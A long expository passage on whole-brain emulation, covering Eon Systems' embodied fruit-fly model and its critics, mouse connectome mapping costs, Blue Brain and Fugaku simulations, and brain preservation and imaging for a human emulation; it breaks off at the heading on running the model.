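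The model has no gap junctions and cannot learn. It also treats all neurons as identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, although the 2025 survey requires a minimal brain emulation to represent diverse cell types. It is best described as a partial, fixed emulation that works well for some short paths from sensation to movement.

### A visual system trained to detect motion

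Eon's virtual fly also includes a model of the visual system. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that detect motion. The wiring and synapse counts came from electron microscopy. This left 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and the strength of a single synapse between a given pair of types. Deep learning adjusted these parameters until the network, with a small decoder, could estimate the motion in video clips.

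The team trained the network without recordings from neurons, so they could use such recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 published studies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening. They also predicted that cell types T4 and T5 detect the direction of movement, as they do in real flies.

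Predicting neural activity well required both the correct wiring and training. Networks with the correct wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the preference for light or dark, but they predicted the preference for direction poorly. Trained networks that had only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly.

### Eon's embodied fly

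Andregg wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" on X on 8 March 2026 and called the result "a real uploaded animal". Wissner-Gross had already posted a video that he described as the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. He told readers they were not watching "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", in a passage that Clark (2026) forwarded to a mailing list in *The First whole-brain emulation*. The posts came without a paper. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published the code for its brain model, which is based on Shiu's 2024 paper, but not for the new part, which joined the brain to a body.

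Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It is much more cautious than the posts and presents the work as an integration of existing models. The brain is Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

The simulation alternates between brain and body in steps of 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, so when a leg touches sugar, for example, sugar-sensing neurons fire. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into simple commands. The body carries these out for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again. Eon Systems concedes that 15-millisecond steps may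 be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

| Neurons read from the brain model | What they control in the body |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
| MN9 (a motor neuron) | Feeding |

Earlier experiments had linked each of these neurons to the relevant behaviour, which supports the choice. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. Eon's engineers also set by hand how strongly a sensation excites the sensory neurons and how much a given firing rate turns the body. They compare the few neurons they used to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let one predict a good deal about the car without modelling its engine.

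The virtual body walks using a set of controllers trained earlier to imitate a real fly's walking. The brain model sends commands to go forward or turn left, and the controllers determine how each of the six legs moves. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026).

A more recent connectome suggests that this is a large omission. It was published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of one adult female, and records which parts of the body the neurons serve. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a simulation of how signals would travel through this wiring. The neurons controlling a body part mostly received their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, and the cognitive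 regions of the brain had only a weak influence on these local loops. These are estimates from anatomy, which can mislead, as the worm's wiring did. If experiments confirm them, the circuits that Eon replaced with trained software control much of a fly's movement.

Eon Systems calls the virtual fly's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The model by Lappalainen and colleagues calculates how the visual neurons would respond to the virtual scene, and Eon copies that activity into the matching neurons of Shiu's model. Yet the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, writes in its critique *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that the activity lighting up beside the fly in the video is this visual activity.

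The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is, but the virtual fly has no appetite. The company accepts that its results do not prove that a fly's wiring is enough to reproduce everything the fly does.

The model includes rough estimates of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, so Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, went too far when he told The Verge that it lacked both. The essay's objection is stronger. Because the controllers can already make the body walk and groom, a short script could replace the connectome by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same.

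Andregg stood by his claim but told The Verge that uploading comes in "different levels". The essay counters that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and so would any brain model that uses real wiring. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, conceded more in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, saying that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

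### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington released an experiment designed to show how little a realistic walk can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They had started the project in December, before Eon's video appeared.

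The fly body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its parts. Brunton's group assigned these signals at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal from a fly's knee might arrive at a neuron that detects the smell of food. They kept the worm's connections fixed and trained only the decoder they added, an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

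The virtual fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly uses to control its legs. The worm network only supplied a rich, changing pattern of activity that depended on the body's movements, and the decoder learned to turn that pattern into steps.

A realistic walk is weak evidence that the brain model behind it works like a fly's brain. It would be strong evidence only if other models were much less likely than a faithful emulation to produce one. But a worm's connectome with a trained decoder also walks like a fly, and so does NeuroMechFly with no connectome.

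Brunton's group argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's in this experiment. They did not test that claim, even though a reviewer whose comments appear with *The digital sphinx* asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that the worm's circuits already produce rhythms, which could help with walking. The same method might fail for non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

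The sphinx was also built differently from Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon, too, had used deep reinforcement learning to connect its parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. Eon had no decoder that could learn to produce walking from arbitrary brain activity. The fly's walking is still not evidence for the brain model, because Eon's controllers can walk without one.

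The sphinx has much less bearing on when the virtual fly feeds or grooms. Feeding depends on a signal that travels through the connectome from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, and no decoder can compensate for wrong wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus and a coauthor of the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network might make NeuroMechFly walk if someone connected it the way Eon did. He is probably right about walking, but the shuffled-weights test from 2024 suggests that a random network would usually fail at feeding. The sphinx also doesn't cast doubt on the predictions that Shiu's team tested in living flies, where success depended on identifying the right neurons.

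### Tests for a real emulation

If lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works for the same reasons as the brain, another test is needed. The Carboncopies Foundation argues for comparing the model's internal activity with the animal's, both when the animal is performing a task and when it is not. For example, it asks whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, a ring of neurons in which a moving patch of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. Shiu's model would fail the comparison at rest, because its neurons are silent without input.

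Recordings can test a model only if the modellers did not use them to build it. The visual model passed such a test, and its results also show why good performance on a task is no substitute for one. In real flies, one type of T4 neuron prefers upward motion. It did so in the best-performing group of the 50 trained networks, but preferred downward motion in another group. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, so task performance barely distinguished the right mechanism from the reverse. A single recording of that neuron would show which group was right. The networks that matched the real neuron also showed the correct behaviour in two other types of neuron that feed into it.

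As with the worm, a harder test is to activate or silence particular neurons and compare the response with the model's prediction. Shiu's team did this for feeding and grooming, but few other parts of the fly model have been tested this way. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* derives a prediction worth testing, that the fly's brain consists largely of small, independent circuits, so stimulating one has little effect on the rest.

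A third kind of test is whether the fly shows behaviour that nobody trained the model or its body to produce. Escape is a candidate for Eon's fly. In the brain model, activating the neurons that detect a rapidly approaching object also activates neurons involved in escape, but Eon had not connected these to the body when it published its account. If a later version replaced the trained controllers with a model of the nerve cord and then dodged an approaching object, the result would be much harder to explain away than the walking was. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets a stricter standard, that an uploaded fly should be able to run indefinitely and respond to new situations as the original would have. A frozen emulation could not meet this standard because the original fly would have learned from those situations.

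All of these tests need a control. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter that researchers ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If the model uses a trained decoder, researchers must also train a new one for the random network, or the comparison will favour the real connectome. Only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to the connectome.

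There is no agreed standard for how faithful an emulation must be. Eon says it is drafting a framework for grading fidelity, and Carboncopies is developing a public challenge to do the same. One of Carboncopies' criteria is that an upload should carry the memories of a particular individual, which the present fly model cannot be shown to meet. The scan destroyed the brain that FlyWire mapped, and Shiu's team made all their comparisons with other flies. Their results support a model of how a typical fruit fly feeds and grooms, but they cannot show whether the model preserves anything the scanned fly had learned.

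## Scaling up to the mouse brain

The house mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fruit fly. Shiu's fly model began with a complete connectome, but no complete connectome exists for any mammal. Researchers have mapped only about 0.2% of the mouse brain at the level of single synapses, and the main obstacle to mapping the rest is cost. Recording the activity of all 70 million neurons may be physically impossible, in which case modellers would have to infer much of the brain's function from its structure.

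### One cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists could not hope to have the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government began the MICrONS project to collect something close to that from a mouse's visual cortex. The New York Times (2025) put the cost at $100 million.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the result in April 2025. A single mouse on a treadmill watched video clips with its head held still, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from an estimated 75,909 neurons over 14 sessions. The team then cut the same piece of cortex into almost 28,000 slices, working in shifts around the clock for 12 days so that someone could stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes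 took six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data.

Software detected 524 million synapses and, with some human help, separated 84,035 neurons from one another. People had proofread the axons of only 1,433 of these neurons, fewer than 2%, and some of those axons were still incomplete. Correcting one axon took between 100 and 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week, so one axon can take from a day to more than two weeks.

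An uncorrected map would be a poor basis for an emulation. The 2025 paper *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The raw data contained more than 10,000 such pairs, but about 97% of them were errors in which the software had merged two cells. A model built from the raw map would have thousands of strong connections that the mouse lacked.

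Two projects are now attempting volumes ten times larger, each about 2% of the brain. One, led from Harvard with $33 million in funding, covers part of the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, and should produce about 25 petabytes of images. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, changes at its funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), seem to have affected the project in 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing. The other, at the Allen Institute, uses two 91-beam electron microscopes to follow a loop that connects the cortex to deeper regions. The Harvard grant's abstract, in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, describes the work as a test of methods that could scale to the whole brain, which is 50 times larger.

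### The price of a whole connectome

In 2023 Wellcome, a British health research foundation, estimated the cost of mapping a complete mouse connectome with electron microscopy. Schons writes in his essay for Asimov Press that the figures made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) goes through Wellcome's costs item by item and explains where savings might come from. Payne wrote it for E11 Bio, the non-profit developing the protein barcodes on which most of the savings depend, so he has a stake in the forecasts.

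| Item | Wellcome, 2023 | Saving Payne expects |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | About 10-fold |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons by software | About $800 million | 10- to 100-fold |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all of it |
| Total | About $8–22 billion | At least 100-fold |

Payne's hundredfold saving would bring the total to between $80 million and $220 million, so Schons's figure is near the optimistic end. The time falls for the same reason as the cost. Wellcome allowed about five of its 17 years for imaging and most of the rest for proofreading. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology.

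**Expansion microscopy** makes imaging cheaper by replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes that cost roughly $175,000 to $250,000. But no instrument has yet combined the necessary speed and resolution. One system imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution was far too coarse to trace every axon. Another method, LICONN, enlarged tissue 16-fold and allowed dense tracing of neurons, but it covered only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole brain, and finishing in five years would take more than 70 microscopes.

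**Protein barcodes** are meant to replace human proofreaders. Viruses carry the genes for 18 harmless proteins into the brain of a living mouse, and each neuron makes a random subset of them, which serves as its barcode. After the animal dies, researchers stain the tissue with antibodies, one group of proteins at a time, to see which proteins each cell contains. The barcode is the same all along a neuron, so if the software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it can look for the matching barcode on the far side. It can also avoid merging two touching fibres if their barcodes differ.

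Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. If they were equally common, about 270 of the mouse's 70 million neurons would share each one. Twenty-seven proteins would give 134 million combinations, which is more than the number of neurons, but the selection is random, so about four neurons in ten would still share a barcode with another. Sharing matters less when the two cells are far apart, so the barcodes do not all need to be unique.

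E11 Bio's first large demonstration used about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of hippocampus. Barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did. Payne planned to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes tenfold each year. Going from that sample to a whole mouse brain would take almost five tenfold increases in volume.

PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, traces neurons in electron microscope images. It cuts the images into fragments, proposes ways to join them, and checks whether each joined shape looks like a real neuron. On mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier method. Schons reports that it allows proofreading at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, proofreading a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years.

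A separate figure from Google supports that estimate. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes cut its errors by 4.4%, equivalent to saving 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the total before this improvement was about 3,600 person-years.

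Cutting proofreading from 100,000 person-years to 3,600 would not be enough for a $100 million connectome. Wellcome's figures imply that each person-year of proofreading costs $70,000 to $210,000, so 3,600 would cost between $250 million and $760 million. Even with Payne's best-case savings on the other items, only about $70 million would be left for proofreading. Barcodes or a better tracing tool would have to remove at least 70% of the work that remains after PATHFINDER.

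The combination is also untested at scale. PATHFINDER's results come from electron microscopy, but the barcodes need light microscopy, and its performance may not carry over to these cheaper images. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they arrive, and any detail it discarded would be unavailable for later checks.

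Each component works on small samples, so a much cheaper connectome is plausible, but the $100 million figure is a target, not a price quote. Januszewski and Rieger still describe whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach", and Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) say in *ConnectomeBench2* that proofreading is still the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

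Some modellers started before they had a connectome. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, modelled rat cortex rather than mouse cortex and used rules to generate the wiring.

Its software placed cells of 60 shapes in a virtual piece of cortex, at the densities found in real tissue. It divided each cell into many compartments and adjusted the ion channels until the cell responded to current as real ones do in a dish. It placed a possible synapse wherever an axon passed close enough to another cell's branches, then deleted synapses until their density matched measurements. The largest version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

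The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and it responded realistically to simulated whisker movements. However, the region it represents is not the part of the cortex that specialises in whiskers. The modellers recreated five laboratory experiments but used two to calibrate the model, which leaves three as tests.

The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. Its wiring is one of many patterns that fit the averages, and it may never have existed in any rat. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a MICrONS paper, has since reported that excitatory neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to be connected than their closeness alone would predict. A wiring rule based only on closeness misses that pattern, even if it produces the right number of synapses.

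In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union made his proposal the basis of the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 and spent about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and shared computing tools but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without a working model of a whole rodent brain.

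Blue Brain's failure is evidence against starting with detail that nobody has measured. It is weaker evidence against copying a brain whose connections are known, because the project never had such a brain to copy.

### A whole cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and included about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected areas. The model divided each neuron into many compartments. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

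The model has as many neurons as a real mouse's cortex, but the cortex contains only about an eighth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between areas. These databases combine data from many mice, so the team generated the detailed wiring, as Blue Brain did. The model's synapses do not change through learning.

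Fugaku's result is encouraging as far as computing goes, because a factor of 32 is small next to the gains computers have made over past decades. Simpler neurons would reduce the load much further. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a whole mouse brain of point neurons or five-compartment neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics chip can already calculate that fast, but holding the model would take four to seven chips, and moving signals between them could still slow the simulation. Modellers can nearly run a simulation of a whole mouse brain, but they do not know what parameter values to use.

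### Digital twins of the visual cortex

A third approach starts from recordings of neural activity and ignores the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (*Nature*, 2025) describes an artificial neural network trained to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos. One part of the network, shared between mice, converts a video into visual features. A second part specifies which features each recorded neuron responds to, and where in the image. Modeling a new mouse requires only enough recordings to fit the second part.

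They call the fitted model a digital twin, a term other researchers use for a language model that imitates one person's opinions. The network learned from natural videos but also predicted responses to kinds of patterns it had not seen, such as moving dots and visual noise, which is harder than predicting responses to new natural videos. The model's description of a neuron also helped predict the neuron's anatomy in the MICrONS data, including its cell type.

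Experimenters can show a digital twin far more images than a living mouse would tolerate, then test the most informative ones on a real animal. They can't use the twin to study the effect of removing a synapse, because it contains no synapses.

None of these three kinds of model is a whole-brain emulation. The digital twin is a simulation because it matches the cortex's outputs through different internal steps. Blue Brain and the Fugaku model are partial models in the spirit of emulation, since they are designed to reproduce the currents, spikes and synapses that cause brain activity. But they leave out most of the brain, and the minimal criteria also require wiring from an accurate connectome. Their wiring is generated, so they would not meet the criteria at any size. Shiu's simple fly model is closer to an emulation than the Fugaku model, even though the Fugaku model has more neurons than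 any fly or worm model.

### Why nobody can record the whole brain

Even with accurate wiring, modellers would need recordings to set the connection strengths. In a worm or a larval fish, they can hope to record almost every neuron. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, only 1.4% of those in the brain, at two images a second. Voltage imaging is much faster, but in the mouse cortex it has followed only about 300 neurons at once.

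Most of the mouse brain lies too deep for light to give sharp images. Electrodes can reach it, but each one displaces tissue, and electronics dense enough to monitor 70 million cells would also heat the brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of 11 laboratories, inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice to sample 267 brain areas during one task. Combining recordings from many mice gives a good picture of a typical mouse, but it can't supply the data missing from a particular mouse, because researchers can't match individual neurons across mice as they can across worms.

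Chemical signals are even harder to track. Studies have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Sensors exist for only a handful.

Dead tissue imposes none of these limits. A laboratory can image it for years and divide it among as many microscopes as the laboratory can afford. A complete map of a mouse's wiring may therefore exist long before anyone has recorded more than a few per cent of a mouse's neurons at once.

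### Inferring function from structure

Because of this gap, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes to learn rules linking structure to function in small animals and apply them to larger brains. Wellcome adds that a mouse connectome would need many smaller samples of mouse brain in which researchers had also measured activity or labelled molecules.

The best evidence that such rules exist in mammals concerns synapse size. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex and measured how strongly a spike in one affected the other. They then found the synapses between the same neurons under an electron microscope. The response increased roughly linearly with synapse size. An electron microscope image therefore provides at least an estimate of a connection's strength.

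The result covers connections between one class of excitatory neuron in one area of cortex. The slope may differ for other cell types and for inhibitory synapses. Size also doesn't directly show how a synapse changes when spikes arrive in quick succession, or how neuromodulators alter it. Molecular labels could supply some of this information. Expansion microscopy can already show more than 20 proteins in one sample, and Payne expects it to reveal ion channels and cell types alongside the wiring.

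Tests on whole circuits have given mixed results. A model built from one larval zebrafish's wiring correctly predicted how different groups of neurons in the circuit that holds the eyes still would respond to eye position. The model of the fly's visual system also succeeded, but the worm's wiring predicted responses poorly. Mammals may be easier to model than the worm if synapses carry more of the signals in mammals, but this is still a guess.

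MICrONS offers a direct way to test this. Experts have matched about 15,000 of its mapped neurons by hand to the same cells in the recordings. Modellers could set connection strengths from synapse size, without using the recorded responses, then check how well the model predicts them. Failure would be hard to interpret, because many of the axons that drive those neurons begin outside the mapped cubic millimetre, and the modellers would have to guess what signals they carried. The ten-cubic-millimetre volumes will reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

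## Preserving, scanning and running a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, some 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. Any scan fine enough to show its synapses would destroy it, so the first volunteer would probably be someone who was already dying. Technicians would have to preserve the brain before it decayed and image all of it, and modellers would have to turn the images into a running model. Researchers have reported good preservation of a whole pig brain and have imaged about a millionth of a human brain in enough detail. One group has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but had to guess how the neurons connect.

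### Preserving the brain

Brain cells begin to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. One way to stop this is chemical fixation, in which technicians pump an aldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. The aldehyde links neighbouring proteins together, which holds the cells' structure in place. Another way is to cool the brain until its chemistry almost stops, but ice can then wreck the tissue. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on a 2026 paper from the company 21st Century Medicine, describes how large ice cavities grossly distorted rabbit brains that experimenters had filled with glycerol and slowly frozen. High concentrations of antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, let the tissue set like glass instead of forming ice, but they also draw water out of the brain and shrink it.

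Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines chemical fixation with cold storage. Technicians fix the brain first, then add cryoprotectant and cool it. Fixation ends all activity in the brain, and nobody knows how to reverse it. The method is therefore better suited to a volunteer who hopes to be emulated than to one who hopes to wake up in the same body.

Nectome, a company in Vancouver, Washington, has adapted this procedure for use after death. In March, Future Timeline (2026) reported the company's latest results, from a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. The preprint describes a pig brain whose neurons, synapses and membranes kept their fine structure. Its abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, presents the work as a step towards a high-fidelity computer model of a human brain.

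The main constraint on preserving a brain is time. Technicians must start washing out the blood and pumping in fixative within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). After that, clots block the small vessels, and the fixative cannot reach the tissue they supply. When the procedure started closer to 18 minutes after cardiac arrest, the cells had clearly broken down, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026).

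A limit of 14 minutes rules out preservation after most deaths, which come at unpredictable times or far from a prepared team. A physician-assisted death can be scheduled. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that Nectome planned to start inviting terminally ill volunteers within months to Oregon, where such deaths are legal. The volunteers would have to donate their bodies and brains for research.

The pig results concern only anatomy. Researchers can check only small samples of a brain that size with electron microscopes, and nobody has yet recovered a memory from a chemically fixed brain.

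### Whether the memories would survive

There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation until the brain falls electrically silent, yet the patient's long-term memories survive. The memories must therefore lie in some lasting structure, but scientists disagree about which. Synapses are the leading candidate, although *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found no conclusive proof that they store these memories. Cooling also poses a problem for the synaptic view, because the small spines that carry many synapses can vanish from mature neurons in the cold and then reappear in the same places on rewarming.

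*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but few respondents gave a figure close to that, and answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

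The survey also asked about building an emulation, which is much harder than decoding one memory. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory use a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of activity from other members of its species, to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62% when the recordings came from the same animal.

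The 40% scenario is much more realistic for a human volunteer. Surgeons have inserted dense electrode probes into patients' brains during operations, but one probe records at most about 100 neurons, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. The imaging methods that follow whole populations of neurons require genetic engineering and cannot currently be used in people. Modellers would have to use the structure of the volunteer's neurons, and data from other brains, to infer how those neurons behaved.

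The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Only 12% of the invited memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded, and 230 of the 312 finished the questionnaire. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation, though the invitation did not reveal the questions. The question also assumed a perfect procedure, which a hospital may not achieve.

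Physicians are more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians about an imaginary elderly patient. Technicians had preserved the patient within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and imaging and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" behind the patient's personality and long-term memories, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future. The gap between the two surveys is hard to interpret, because the physicians' question also covered personality and revival, and few physicians study how memory works.

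The physicians' views matter more for the procedure itself. In the United States, preservation can legally begin only after the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that 70.7% of the physicians would allow a dying patient to take heparin, which reduces the clots that block the fixative. Fewer (44.3%) would let technicians begin preservation once the drugs for an assisted death had made the patient unconscious but before the heart stopped, while 28.8% would not. If the law allowed this, the 14-minute limit would matter much less.

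### Imaging 1.2 million cubic millimetres

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at the level of synapses came from an operation for epilepsy. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published electron microscope images of a slab of temporal cortex 170 micrometres thick and about 1.05 cubic millimetres in volume. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the images took up 1.4 petabytes, and software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. Reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells.

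The report gives two figures for the sample's share of a whole brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. Dividing the sample's volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres by a brain volume of 1.2 million gives about 0.00009%. The first figure is about right for a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres, which is at the top of the normal range. The second is almost 90 times too small, and is probably the fraction 0.0000009 rounded up to 0.000001, with a percent sign added by mistake.

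The time needed to image a whole brain depends on the number of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels and the brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. A fast electron microscope with many beams can image about 200 million voxels a second, or 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year, so one microscope would need about 190,000 years. At 100 million voxels a second, which is also a typical rate for these machines, it would need about 380,000 years. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 years of microscope time, which is between these two figures.

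Expansion microscopy is currently slower. One microscope running continuously at the speed of LICONN, the version that allows dense tracing of neurons, would image 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and need about 900,000 years for a human brain. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every axon. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

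| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes needed to finish in five years | Rough cost of the microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 38,000 | $19–380 billion |
| Expansion microscopy today | 900,000 | 180,000 | $36–90 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with optics 56 times faster | 16,000 | 3,200 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

The costs use instrument prices from the 2026 forum memo on emulation and AI and leave out staff, buildings and repairs. The cheapest option depends on a combination of methods that nobody has demonstrated, and its cost covers only one pass over the tissue. Labelling 20 proteins, at four to six per pass, would take four or five passes and raise the total to between 64,000 and 80,000 microscope-years. Swelling the tissue 16-fold in each direction would turn 1.2 litres of brain into almost 5,000 litres of gel. Technicians would have to process the gel in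 perhaps a million small blocks, and software would have to follow axons from one block to the next.

Storing the images would be expensive. At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole brain would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. Scaling up from the 2024 sample, whose images took up 1.4 petabytes, gives 1.6 zettabytes, so the figure is realistic. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 2.4 zettabytes would cost about $580 billion a year. The best compression method reported so far shrinks such images by up to 128 times, which could reduce the bill to about $4.5 billion a year. The wiring diagram that software extracts from the images would take up only a few petabytes, so a project could avoid most of the expense by deleting images as it went, but it then couldn't go back to them if the software turned out to have made a systematic error.

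Tracing the neurons would be harder still. At 3.5 hours per neuron, correcting the traces of 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. At the rate reported for Google's newer tracing tool on mouse tissue, the work would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years. Mapping a human connectome therefore depends on tracing software that needs almost no human correction.

A coarser map could come much sooner. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, uses intense X-rays to image brain tissue at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning a whole human brain would take about two years and three months. The images would show cells and long-range connections but not individual synapses, so they could not supply the wiring for an emulation. Some theoretical proposals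 would expand the tissue before the X-ray scan to reach synaptic resolution.

Nobody could repeat the scan on the same brain. If modellers later needed data on a protein that no one had labelled, they could not get it for that volunteer. This is a strong reason to complete and test at least one mouse emulation before scanning a person.

### Running the model

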